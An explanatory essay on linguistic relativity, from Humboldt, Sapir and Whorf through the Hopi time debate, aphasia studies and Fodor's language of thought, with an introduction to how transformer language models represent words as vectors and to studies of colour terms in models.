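# Linguistic relativity and how language models represent concepts

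## Words, concepts and the vectors inside a language model

Linguistic relativity is the idea that the language people speak influences how they think. In its strong form, a language fixes which thoughts its speakers can have. In its weak form, differences between languages cause some differences in how people perceive, remember or reason. Linguists, psychologists and philosophers argued about both forms for decades when they could study only humans. They can now also study language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

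Colour is the usual example. English has one everyday word, "blue", for a range that Russian divides into *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) point out in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* that Russian has no general word for the whole range. Children learn both words early, and both behave like other basic colour words.

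Russian speakers have to choose between a word for light blue and a word for dark blue, while English speakers can call both "blue". This difference might affect only speech, or the habit of choosing might carry over into tasks that need no words. Winawer and colleagues found that Russian speakers tell a light blue from a dark one faster than they tell apart two blues with the same name, as we would expect if the habit carries over. This does not show that English speakers cannot think of the two blues as different kinds. When the same researchers asked people to sort a series of twenty blues, English speakers put the border between "light blue" and "dark blue" at position 8.6 on average, and Russian speakers at 8.7.

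At a minimum, a model trained on Russian text might learn which word Russians use for which colour. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They gave it 330 colours as hex codes (such as #FF0000 for red) and asked it to pick the best name for each from a list of fifteen, in English and then in Russian. In Russian, GPT-4 chose *siniy* most often for 18 colours and *goluboy* most often for 33. Among 51 Russian speakers who did the same task, the counts were 29 and 26.

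Marjieh and colleagues take the result as support for the view that language can reshape perception, which seems too strong. The Russian list offered two words for blue, and the answers would look the same if GPT-4 represented each colour the same way in every language and only chose a word in the relevant language at the end. GPT-4 also handles both languages, so the comparison is more like one bilingual person answering twice than a Russian speaker against an English speaker.

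A cleaner test would copy one learner and teach the copies different words. Tomasello, Shaman and colleagues (2026), in *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*, did this with a simulation of twelve areas of the human cortex. The simulation is not a language model and processes no text. They first exposed the network to patterns representing two blues and two greens, then taught one copy a single label for both blues and the other a separate label for each. Both copies learned one label for the greens. Afterwards, the two blues produced more distinct activity in the copy that had two labels for them. The researchers chose the learning rules and how much the blues overlapped, so the simulation shows one way labels could make representations more distinct, but not that they do so in people. Asking whether something similar happens in a language model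 requires some terms for concepts and then for vectors.

### Words, meanings, concepts and categories

A word is an item in a language, with a sound, a spelling and a grammar. Its meaning is what it contributes to the sentences that contain it. Words and meanings do not match one to one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of "school", which can mean a building ("the school burned down") or an institution ("the school is strict"). "Bank" has two unrelated meanings.

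A category is a set of things, such as all birds or all the shades that count as *siniy*. Cognitive scientists generally define a concept as a mental representation that picks out such a set, according to Medin and Rips in *Concepts and Categories*. By convention, the word is written "bird" and the concept BIRD. Concepts are useful for inference. Someone who recognises a cylindrical object as a flashlight can expect batteries, a switch and a beam of light without having seen them.

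Philosophers dispute this definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), some think a concept is an ability, such as telling cats from other things, while others think it is an abstract object that exists whether or not anyone has it in mind. But cognitive scientists treat concepts as mental representations by default, and this view most directly gives researchers something to look for inside a machine. We therefore use "concept" to mean an internal representation that groups things together and that a person or a system can use in inference, whether or not a word exists for it.

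In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) studied groupings such as "things to take from one's home during a fire", which includes children, the dog, the stereo and a blanket. English has no single word for this category, and its members hardly resemble one another, yet a person in a burning house can put it together on the spot and reason with it. Barsalou found that people treat some members of such categories as better examples than others, just as they do with "fruit" or "furniture". But ad hoc categories are much less established in memory, which Barsalou attributes to people rarely thinking of them. Words could therefore help establish concepts in memory, since using a word every day is one way to keep thinking of its concept, but this doesn't imply that a concept can't exist without a word.

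The opposite mistake is to see a concept wherever something responds differently to two things. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/, but most have never thought about /r/. The philosopher Robert Brandom compares mere discrimination to a thermometer, which responds to temperature but infers nothing from it. Similarly, if a model stores different numbers for *siniy* and *goluboy*, this shows only that it distinguishes two strings of letters. Before calling the difference conceptual, one would want evidence that it affects the model's reasoning, for example by changing what the model concludes about an object of that colour.

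### From text to vectors and back

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard design. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by present standards, but it goes through the steps that matter here and its sizes are easy to state. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* runs it on the unfinished sentence "Alice is my aunt, so my mother is her".

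**Tokens.** The program first cuts the text into tokens, pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. Its makers did not choose them by meaning. As the tutorial *transformers explained again* describes the method, the list starts with 256 single characters and grows by taking in the commonest sequences in a body of text, beginning with a space followed by "t", until it reaches a preset size. Common words end up as one token, rare words as several, and no string is impossible to write, because single characters remain available. The sentence about Alice becomes ten tokens, each with a number:

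| Alice | is | my | aunt | , | so | my | mother | is | her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14862 | 318 | 616 | 25949 | 11 | 523 | 616 | 2802 | 318 | 607 |

Both occurrences of "is" have the number 318, and both occurrences of "my" have 616. The numbers only identify the words, so it means nothing that 616 is closer to 607 than to 2802.

**Embeddings.** The model uses each number to look up a row in a table. The row is the token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) with 768 entries. The table has 50,257 rows, so it holds about 38.6 million numbers, nearly a third of the 124 million in the whole model. At this stage the two occurrences of "is" have identical embeddings. GPT-2 then adds a second vector to each embedding to mark the token's position in the text.

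**Layers and activations.** The vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions into the vector at the current position, and a second operation transforms each vector by itself. The result at a given layer and position is an activation, and unlike an embedding it depends on the preceding text. The two occurrences of "is" therefore have different activations, since one follows "Alice" and the other follows "so my mother". The first can never reflect the word "mother", because in models of this kind information flows only from left to right. At the last position, the vector for "her" started out the same as it would in "her coat" or "I saw her". To be useful for predicting the next word, it has to incorporate information from "aunt" and "mother".

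**Vocabulary scores.** After the last layer, the model computes a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. It multiplies the final activation by the token's output vector, number by number, and adds up the products. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, "sister", "friend" and "coat", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the whole procedure for the next one.

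*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how the vector inside a language model changes between the first layer and the last. At the first layer it carries little more than the identity of the current token, and by the last layer the model's prediction can be read directly from it. Anything in the model that deserves to be called a concept has to be somewhere between those layers or spread across them.

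All the numbers in the tables and layers start out close to random. Training sets them, by showing the model text and adjusting every number slightly so that the token which really came next becomes more probable. Nobody supplies definitions. If the vectors for *siniy* and *goluboy* in a text-only model carry any information about colour, it comes from the company those words keep. (Many newer models train on images too, and GPT-4 already did, which is one more reason to be careful with the colour-naming result.)

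### Cosine similarity

Researchers need a way to say that two vectors are alike, and the one they report most often is cosine similarity. It measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their length:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, the same multiply-and-add that produces the vocabulary scores. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

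Suppose a toy model used two numbers per token instead of 768, with *siniy* at (3, 4), *goluboy* at (4, 3) and the Russian word for "mother" at (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5, because 3² + 4² = 25. The dot product of *siniy* and *goluboy* is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so their cosine similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96. For *siniy* and "mother" it is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, so the two vectors are at a right angle. A vector at (6, 8) would have a similarity of 1 with *siniy* even though it is twice as long, and one at (−3, −4) would have a similarity of −1. Some papers report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, or 0.04 for the two blues.

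The cosine similarity between two word vectors is hard to interpret without comparing it with the similarities of other pairs. In some layers of real models, nearly all vectors point in roughly the same direction, so a similarity of 0.9 may be ordinary.

In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) gave six models descriptions of colours in up to ten languages, including Russian, and computed the cosine distance between every pair of colours within each language. They then measured how closely the pattern of distances in one language matches the pattern in another, for example whether "red" and "orange", if close together in English, are also close together in Russian. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The average score over pairs of languages falls from 0.71 at the embeddings to 0.56 at the last layer in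 Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.62 to 0.29 in Qwen2.5-7B.

Agreement should fall somewhat by the last layer, since that layer has to prepare a token in one particular language. Loyola and colleagues note that part of the early agreement probably comes from pieces of text that the languages share. The Russian set had only 200 descriptions, compared with 4,677 in English, and an average over all colours cannot isolate the two blues. Still, whether a model's colours are the same in two languages may depend on the layer one looks at.

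### Three questions about models

People who ask whether language models support linguistic relativity tend to conflate three questions: where a model's concepts come from, whether its languages share them, and whether it reasons in words. A model might learn all its concepts from text, yet use the same concepts in every language and do most of its reasoning without words.

1. **Do a model's concepts come from language?** For a model trained only on text the answer looks trivial, since text is all it gets. But text is also about something. The distances between colour words in a model could reflect how colours look, by way of what people write about them, or only the habits of the writers.

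2. **Do those concepts differ from one language to another?** This is the closest counterpart to the Russian blues. A different word at the output, such as GPT-4's *goluboy*, is not enough for a yes. The difference would have to show up in the activations before the model settles on a word, or in judgements that do not consist of choosing one.

3. **Does a model reason in words?** Models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps are certainly words. Each written token, however, is itself the product of many layers of arithmetic on vectors. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a case in which the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, to count to five and introspect. They could read "halfway" and "done" from its middle layers, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. That looks like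 silent speech, but their method works by matching activations to tokens in the vocabulary, so it would return words even if the model's own format were something else.

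## What Sapir and Whorf claimed, and the strong and weak forms

In 1820 Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian philosopher and linguist, wrote that languages differ not only in their sounds and signs but also as views of the world. He thought that languages that inflect their words, such as German, were the most perfect, and that this explained why their speakers dominated other peoples.

Franz Boas, an anthropologist who studied the native languages of North America, rejected the ranking. He also doubted that language and culture go together. In the *Handbook of American Indian Languages* (1911), he uses the example of the Athapascan languages, spoken in the northwest of the continent, in parts of California, and in Arizona and New Mexico. These languages are so alike that they must have a common ancestor. Yet the Californian Athapascans live much like other Californian tribes, and those of the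 southwest have taken on customs from their neighbours. If language and culture went together, one would expect these groups to have more in common.

Boas noticed that people's language affects what they hear. Pawnee has a weakly trilled sound that European listeners took sometimes for an *l* and sometimes for an *r*, *n* or *d*. Some observers concluded from cases like this that speakers of Indigenous American languages pronounced their words carelessly. According to Boas, the sound stayed the same, and the listeners were fitting it to the sounds of their own languages. He could often tell a fieldworker's nationality from the way they spelled the words they recorded. Few people would dispute this effect, but it concerns only how people hear speech.

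Edward Sapir, a student of Boas, made a much broader claim. According to *The immediate sources of the 'Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis'*, he at first treated language as a product of culture, but by the end of the 1920s he saw it more as a template for the rest of culture. In *The Status of Linguistics as a Science*, Sapir (1929) wrote that people are "very much at the mercy" of their society's language, and that different societies live in "distinct worlds, not merely the same world with different labels attached". In a more modest example from perception, he wrote that if someone draws a dozen lines of different shapes, we see them as straight, crooked, curved or zigzag because those words suggest the grouping.

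Sapir was trying to persuade anthropologists, sociologists and psychologists that they needed linguistics, which may explain his grander phrases. In the same passage he writes that language habits "predispose" people to certain interpretations, a much weaker claim than that people are at the mercy of their language. In a text published in 1946, after his death, he and Morris Swadesh call it naive to suppose that analysing experience depends on the patterns of a language.

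### Grammar before vocabulary

Benjamin Lee Whorf, who worked for a fire insurance company, joined Sapir's classes at Yale in 1931 and became the person most associated with the idea. He died in 1941, and most readers know his essays from a 1956 collection, *Language, Thought, and Reality*.

*The Relation of Habitual Thought and Behavior to Language* (Whorf, 1941) begins with reports of fires. Workers took great care around full gasoline drums but smoked and dropped cigarette stubs around drums they called "empty", although these held explosive vapour and were perhaps more dangerous than the full ones. Whorf used this anecdote, which people tend to remember, to introduce his point about grammar. He suspected that grammatical categories such as plural, gender and tense have a much wider influence than single words, because speakers apply them to nearly everything and rarely notice them.

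In *Science and Linguistics*, Whorf (1940) argues that English nouns and verbs, for example, do not match a division in nature between things and events, though English speakers might suppose they do. "Lightning", "spark" and "wave" are nouns although they refer to brief events, while "persist" and "dwell" are verbs although they refer to lasting states. He reports that Hopi words for brief events, such as lightning, a flame or a puff of smoke, have to be verbs. Clouds and storms last just long enough for their words to be nouns.

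This shows that English does not reserve nouns for things that last, but not that English speakers think lightning lasts, which presumably nobody does. Whorf often infers how speakers must conceive of something from how their language classifies it.

Whorf was also interested in grammatical categories that aren't marked by a prefix or ending. Regular English verbs mark the past tense with *-ed*, but a name like "Jane" has no marker for gender, which becomes visible only when speakers go on to say "she". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whorfianism*, Whorf thought these hidden patterns, which show up only in how words combine, mattered more than any list of words.

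### From a principle to a hypothesis

Whorf's "new principle of relativity" holds that observers will not reach the same picture of the universe from the same physical evidence unless their linguistic backgrounds are similar or "can in some way be calibrated". He presented it as something linguists had discovered by comparing grammars, not as a conjecture for psychologists to test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he saw no need for a test because he took it for granted that people think in a language and had found that languages differ in structure. If both are true, then speakers of different languages think differently. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that all thinking takes place in a language.

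It is unclear how strong a claim Whorf meant to make, since his writings support both forms. He wrote that "inexorable laws of pattern", of which people are unconscious, control the forms of their thoughts. But he also held that people probably perceive space in much the same way regardless of their language, and he cited experiments on vision in support. He denied that languages and cultures correlate, citing the Hopi and the Ute, whose cultures differ even though their languages are about as similar as English and German.

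Harry Hoijer, another of Sapir's students, later coined the name "Sapir-Whorf hypothesis" in a paper written for a 1953 conference on Whorf's work and published in 1954. He set out to clarify the hypothesis but never stated it. He came closest when he called language a way of "defining experience for its speakers". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this is false if read literally, because cats feel pain and hunger without any language.

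Also in 1954, Roger Brown and Eric Lenneberg gave psychologists a testable question by asking whether a language's colour words affect how its speakers classify colours. In 1972, Julia Penn helped popularise the division into strong and weak forms, which neither Sapir nor Whorf had used.

### Four versions and the Spanish "you"

The weak form covers several claims that differ in when the influence occurs and how long it lasts. The Spanish words for "you" help to separate them. English speakers say "you" to everyone, but a Spanish speaker addressing one person has to choose between the familiar *tú* and the formal *usted*. The verb ending shows the choice even when the speaker leaves the pronoun out.

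In a hypothetical experiment, Spanish and English speakers watch silent clips of people greeting each other. Later they see pairs of clips and pick the one they saw before. In some pairs, the clips differ only in that one greeting is stiff and the other is warm.

The strong form is usually called linguistic determinism. On this view, people who speak only English could not think of a relationship as formal or familiar. They plainly can, since they decide every day whether to write "Dear Dr Lopez" or "Hi Ana". Also, if such a claim were true of English, nobody could state it in ordinary English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count this as a refutation, because speakers could coin new words for what they were missing, but this difficulty does make good examples hard to find.

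A more plausible claim is that language has a lasting influence on non-linguistic thought. Years of choosing between *tú* and *usted* might train Spanish speakers to notice formality even when they don't need words. They would then do better with the clips, even while repeating digits aloud, which makes it hard to use words for anything else.

Alternatively, language might influence a task only while people are using words to do it. Spanish speakers might silently label each greeting *tú* or *usted* as they watch, and remember the label. English speakers could do the same with "formal" and "friendly", but they have less practice. If so, the Spanish speakers' advantage should disappear when they have to repeat digits.

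The psychologist Dan Slobin made a still narrower claim in *Thinking for speaking* (1987), about the thinking people do while they prepare to speak. This thinking consists of picking out those characteristics of an event that fit some conception of it and are "readily encodable in the language", as McNeill and Duncan (1998) quote him in *Growth Points in Thinking-For-Speaking*. On this view, a Spanish speaker would attend closely to formality when about to address one of the people in the clips, or to repeat their conversation in Spanish, and would stop once the talking was over.

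The versions make different predictions:

| Version | Can people who speak only English grasp the distinction? | Do Spanish speakers do better with the silent clips? | Do they still do better while repeating digits? | Do they attend more to formality while preparing to speak Spanish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic determinism | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lasting influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
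| Influence only while words are in use | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thinking for speaking | Yes | No | No | Yes |

All four predict the last column, so an experiment in which people watch something and then describe it cannot tell them apart.

Slobin's proposal starts from what a language obliges its speakers to add to a message. *Language and Thought* (Gerrig and Banaji, 1994) gives the example of a child who sees her father throw a ball. She could report this in any language, but each would also require her to mark different things. In English, she has to mark the throw as past, with "threw". *Language as Mind Tools* (Brown and Levinson, 2009) quotes a 1996 passage in which Slobin says that children who learn a first language also learn a particular way of thinking for speaking.

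The claim is hard to deny in its simplest form, since nobody can choose correctly between *tú* and *usted* without considering their relationship with the listener. It becomes more interesting when it predicts more than word choice, such as which parts of a scene speakers look at.

Studying bilingual people could help test whether language affects thought only while someone prepares to speak, as Slobin held, or has a lasting influence. McNeill and Duncan note that many bilingual people feel they think differently when they switch languages. Slobin's view would be favoured if someone who speaks both Spanish and English attends more to formality only when preparing to speak Spanish. Whether to call his view a kind of linguistic relativity or a rival to it is mostly a matter of terminology. *imagery for speaking* (2008) treats it as an extension of Whorf's view, since Whorf wrote about habitual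 thought as a settled system, whereas Slobin was interested in thought as it unfolds in conversation.

### Versions that are true but uninteresting

In *The Stuff of Thought* (2007), the psychologist Steven Pinker lists five "banal" versions of the hypothesis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them all aside as truisms:

- **People learn much of what they know by reading and talking.** This is an effect of what people said, and they could have said it in another language.
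- **The wording of a sentence can affect how people see an event.** Two sentences in the same language can do this, so it requires no difference between languages.
- **A language's vocabulary reflects what its speakers deal with and think about.** Here the influence runs from life to language.
- **Language is thought, if "language" just means meanings.** This is true only because of how it defines the word.
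- **When people think about a thing, its name is one of the attributes they can think about.** Speakers of every language can do this, and it need not affect anything else they think.

Critics of Whorf can accept all five, since none predicts that a difference between two languages will cause their speakers to perform some task differently.

The story about Eskimo words for snow relates to the claim about vocabulary. Whorf wrote that Eskimo speakers use different words for falling snow, slushy snow and other kinds, but he didn't say how many words there were. The figures of dozens or hundreds come from later retellings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them an urban legend. Even an accurate long list would show only that people have words for the things they deal with.

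### What a testable claim looks like

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes that a testable version should have two parts:

- **Linguistic part:** feature F is obligatory in language 1 and optional in language 2.
- **Psychological part:** speaking language 1 bears relation R to cognitive effect C.

In the Spanish example, F is the marking of formality when saying "you", and C might be a better memory for stiff and warm greetings. The feature has to be obligatory because speakers who can omit it may never form the habit. If it were optional in both languages, a difference between the two groups of speakers would more likely come from something else, such as their culture.

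The strength of the claim depends on R, which could mean that speaking Spanish causes the better memory, makes it slightly more likely, or merely goes along with it. Most defenders of linguistic relativity want to claim a cause, which is difficult to establish because Spanish and English speakers differ in upbringing and manners as well as in pronouns, and the manners might explain the better memory. Whorf thought that language patterns and cultural norms had mostly "grown up together", so that it is hard to credit either one alone.

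The two parts also need different evidence. Linguists must show that the languages differ as claimed, and psychologists must show that the speakers differ as claimed. Either part can be false while the other is true.

Researchers must be able to measure C separately from the linguistic difference itself. Suppose someone claims that Spanish speakers think more about formality, and offers as evidence that they say *tú* to some people and *usted* to others. The psychological claim then only repeats the linguistic one, and no observation of Spanish speakers could count against it. McNeill and Duncan say that arguments based on speech alone stay within a logical circle. The colour-naming test with GPT-4 had the same problem.

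A non-linguistic task, such as remembering the silent clips, avoids the circularity. Researchers may still need to add verbal interference, because people can talk to themselves during the task. Thinking for speaking is harder to study this way because it happens only around speech. But researchers could still measure something other than the spoken sentence, such as where people look before they begin to talk.

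Whorf's gasoline drum example has a different problem. Dropping a cigarette stub is behaviour rather than speech, so it is the right kind of effect. But Whorf inferred from the workers' carelessness that the word "empty" had misled them, then used the word to explain the carelessness. Lenneberg criticised this reasoning as circular. Gasoline vapour is hard to see, so someone who looked into a drained drum might think it safe without calling it anything. To show that the word was responsible, one would need to compare people who describe such drums differently.

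### The dispute over Hopi time

Whorf's most elaborate example was Hopi, a language with some 5,000 speakers in northeastern Arizona. He noted that English speakers use the same grammar for "ten men" and "ten days", even though ten men can stand together and nobody experiences ten days at once. Whorf argued that this shared grammar leads English speakers to picture time as a series of units, "like a row of bottles".

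According to Whorf, Hopi speakers have no such pattern. Instead of "they stayed ten days", they say the equivalent of "they left after the tenth day". Their words for "summer" and "morning" are a kind of adverb, closer to "when it is summer", so nobody says "this summer" or "summer is hot". Hopi verbs have no past, present and future tenses. A speaker marks a statement as a report, an expectation or a general truth, and uses the report form for both present and past events. Hopi speakers also don't use words for space to talk about time, as English speakers do with "a long time".

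Whorf concluded from this that the Hopi experience time as "getting later" and not as a length. He suggested that for them each new day is like another visit from the same man, so what people do today affects how he will be tomorrow. Whorf connected this with the Hopi's thorough preparation for events, which an official called the Crier Chief announces well in advance.

Most of the evidence for that conclusion is itself grammatical, so the argument is largely circular. The preparations are evidence from behaviour, but Whorf also attributed them to farming conditions, since the Hopi had poor soil and little rain and could not count on a crop without extensive precautions.

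The linguistic part also had problems. Whorf got most of his information from one man, Ernest Naquayouma, who lived in Manhattan, and added to it on a short trip to the reservation in 1938. In a 1936 paper he had described the three verb forms as tenses, but two years later he renamed the same forms "assertions".

Ekkehart Malotki, a linguist who did four years of research on the reservation, replied in 1983 with *Hopi Time*, a study of about 600 pages. It opens with a Hopi sentence that contains expressions for "the following day", "early in the morning" and "around that time". Malotki described calendars, notched sticks and knotted strings for keeping track of days. He also found that Hopi speakers do use spatial words for time, such as *ep*, which means both "there" and "then". He analysed the verb ending *-ni* as a future tense, which would give Hopi two tenses, future and non-future.

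Some of this evidence is less damaging to Whorf's claims than it looks. To show that the Hopi count days, Malotki cited words such as *payistala*, "the third day" of a ceremony, which literally means "three-times-day". But the word refers to the third day rather than a stretch of three days, and this roughly matches how Whorf said the Hopi count. Bernard Comrie, a specialist in tense, called Malotki's case "devastating" but was not convinced that *-ni* marks future tense. The ending also appears in sentences such as "I was going to smile", so it may mark events as unreal rather than future. If so, Hopi would have no tenses, as Whorf thought.

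John Lucy, who defends a form of linguistic relativity, objects that Malotki refuted a claim Whorf never made. Lucy argues that when Whorf denied that Hopi has any expression for "what we call 'time'", he meant that the Hopi concept differs from the English one, not that the Hopi have none. That reading seems right for Whorf's 1941 essay, which discusses the Hopi sense of duration at length. In 1940 Whorf did call Hopi a "timeless language", but in the same essay he wrote that it recognises "psychological time". Lucy's defence does not help Whorf with the spatial words. Whorf had noticed a few and dismissed them in a footnote as exceptions, but Malotki's examples suggest that they are not exceptional.

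In the schema, Whorf and Malotki disagreed about F, and neither measured C. Malotki showed that much of the grammatical difference Whorf's argument needed doesn't exist. A mistake about Hopi grammar gives us no reason to think that the Spanish words for "you" or the Russian words for blue have no effect, though many readers took Malotki's work as a refutation of linguistic relativity in general.

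## Whether thought is possible without language

Whorf assumed that people think in the language they speak. If so, they could not have a thought their language cannot express, which is what linguistic determinism claims. Critics reply that babies and animals think without any language, that some adults can still reason after losing most of their language to brain damage, and that people often have an idea before they have a word for it.

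None of these replies fully rules out linguistic determinism. Babies may think without words, but their thinking could come to depend on language once they learn to speak. Adults who lose their language used it for decades, and it could have shaped their concepts in that time. Someone who coins a word already speaks a language and may have drawn the idea from it.

### Infants and animals

Human infants and other primates appear to perceive both small and large quantities without number words, as *Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005) notes. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) cites research showing that primates, crows and their relatives, elephants, and cephalopods such as octopuses solve problems and draw inferences.

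An animal can respond sensibly without using a concept. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and monkeys that hear a recording will climb, look up or scan the ground. They could do this by linking each sound to one action, without inferring anything. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a harder test, in which chimpanzees judged relations between relations. For example, two matching cups are like two matching shoes because each pair matches. Chimpanzees with no language training did as well as Sarah, a chimpanzee who had such training. But the chimpanzees without language training had learned to associate arbitrary tokens with abstract relations, and Xie and Alanwar think this is why they succeeded. If so, the task may require symbols even though it doesn't require language.

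It is also hard to tell how an animal reached the correct answer. Suppose an ape watches someone hide food in one of two cups, sees that the left cup is empty, and picks the other. It might have reasoned that the food is in the left cup or the right cup, and not in the left, so it must be in the right. Or it might just have avoided an empty cup. Carey (2023), in *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*, sees no good evidence that creatures without language have symbols for words like "or" and "not".

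The philosopher Donald Davidson went much further, arguing in 1975 that a creature cannot have beliefs unless it understands that beliefs can be mistaken, and that it can gain this understanding only by interpreting what others say. By this standard, babies and animals have no beliefs. But a chimpanzee can group things and draw conclusions from the grouping without knowing what a belief is, and that is enough for it to have a concept.

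### Arithmetic with almost no grammar

Varley and colleagues studied three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. All had suffered extensive damage to the left side of the brain at least three years before the tests. One, S.O., had been a university professor with advanced skills in mathematics.

In one language test, the men heard a sentence such as "The man killed the lion" and chose between a picture of that event and a picture of the lion killing the man. None of them did better than someone guessing. They did much better at arithmetic:

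| Task | Maximum score | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a spoken word to a picture | 66 | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Name a picture aloud | 60 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Match a spoken sentence to one of two pictures (guessing gives 50) | 100 | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Subtraction | 20 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Division | 20 | 19 | 11 | 16 |
| Subtraction in both orders, such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 | 40 | 40 | 35 | 37 |
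| Calculations with brackets | 64 | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The researchers chose some of the problems to resemble grammar. The subtractions 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers in a different order, just as the two sentences about the lion contain the same words in a different order. The men could keep track of the order in the subtraction but not in the sentence. A bracketed expression in arithmetic is like a clause inside another clause. Someone who ignores the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6. The three men made mistakes on the bracket problems, but only seven of their errors in total came from ignoring the brackets in this way.

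Another task required the men to apply a rule repeatedly, as speakers do when they add one clause after another. They had to write a number between two whole numbers, then a bigger one still below the upper limit, and so on. S.O., who could not produce a phrase or a clause in speech or writing, wrote 2.9, 2.99 and 2.995. He then raised the last digit to get 2.997 and 2.999 before going back to adding digits.

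The men probably did not silently turn the problems into number words, because they were much worse with number words than with numerals. All three scored 100% when they had to count out the quantity shown by a numeral or write the numeral for a quantity. S.O. scored 14% when he had to write the word for a quantity. P.R. could say number words, but he found the right one by counting up from one, so he had no way to arrive at "zero".

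The men still understood many single words, so the results are stronger evidence about grammar than about vocabulary. The men had also presumably learned numerals, which are symbols, with the help of speech. Varley and colleagues accept that number words and grammar might help children learn mathematics, even if adults can later do without them.

Many people with aphasia have trouble with numbers. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* cites several earlier series of patients in which those with global aphasia, the most severe kind, also had the worst problems with numbers. But language areas lie close to areas that support other kinds of thinking, so one stroke can easily damage both. If arithmetic required intact grammar, nobody with grammar as poor as these three men's could do it. A few clear exceptions are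 therefore better evidence about what arithmetic requires than a general tendency for the two problems to occur together.

### Other minds and brain scans

Some people with severe aphasia can also work out what others believe. Researchers often test this with false beliefs. Suppose Ana puts her keys in a drawer and someone moves them while she is out. To predict that she will look in the drawer, a person has to ignore where the keys really are. Fedorenko and colleagues describe a person with severely impaired grammar who did as well on such tasks as people without brain damage. They also cite other patients who could plan, find their way around, and reason about causes.

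Brain scans provide a different kind of evidence. Researchers find a person's language areas by comparing brain activity while the person reads or hears language with activity during a task that looks or sounds similar but involves no language. The areas that respond more to language are in the left frontal and temporal lobes. They respond most to sentences, less to lists of unconnected words, and least to invented words such as "blunker".

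Researchers can then see what these areas do while the same person thinks about something else. Fedorenko and colleagues report that the areas stay largely inactive during mathematics, formal logic, working-memory tasks, reading computer code and thinking about what others believe. Other brain networks become active instead, including one that responds to many kinds of difficult problem and another that responds to thinking about people's minds.

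Brain scans alone cannot show whether a task requires language, because an area may be active without being necessary. In one study that Fedorenko and colleagues cite, pictures of events activated the language areas, though less than sentences about the same events. But people with severe aphasia did as well as others on a wordless task about events. The evidence from scans and the evidence from patients are more convincing together than either is alone.

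In 2026, Fedorenko's group published further evidence on logic in Kean, Fung and colleagues' *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*. According to MIT's *Separating logic and language*, people with severely impaired language can perform well on tasks that require logical reasoning, and healthy people do not use their language areas for such reasoning. Logic is an important case because the sentences of a logical argument look so much like thoughts in words.

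### Ideas that come before their words

In 2024, Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan proposed the word "anendophasia" for having no inner speech. They must have had the concept before they had a word for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists and philosophers think about unnamed concepts as part of their work.

A determinist could reply that English already had the words "no inner speech", so the example shows only that a concept does not need its own word. The language as a whole might still limit what its speakers can think. This makes determinism easier to defend but much less interesting, because English speakers can express most of what Russian speakers can with phrases such as "light blue".

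### Fodor's language of thought

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people think in an inner code with its own symbols and rules for combining them, rather than in a language like English or Russian. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares this code to the machine language of a computer. On this view, English speakers translate between English and the code, and a baby or an animal can have the code without having a language to translate it into.

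One reason to think the code is not English is that English is ambiguous. If Ana thinks her brother is at the bank, she knows whether she means a river bank or a financial one, though the English sentence could mean either. Fedorenko and colleagues make a similar point, and add that ambiguity is useful in communication because speakers can reuse short words and leave out what listeners already know.

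Fodor's main argument is about how children learn words:

1. To learn the word "dog", a child has to find out which things it applies to.
2. The child does this by guessing, for example that "dog" applies to dogs, and checking the guess against how people use the word.
3. The child can make this guess only if it can already represent dogs as a kind of thing.
4. Therefore the child had the concept DOG before it learned the word.

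Since this would be true even of a child's first word, the child could not have made the guess in English. The argument also implies that nobody can gain a basic concept by learning a language. If so, a language could give people names for their concepts and a way to combine and share them, but it could not determine which concepts they have.

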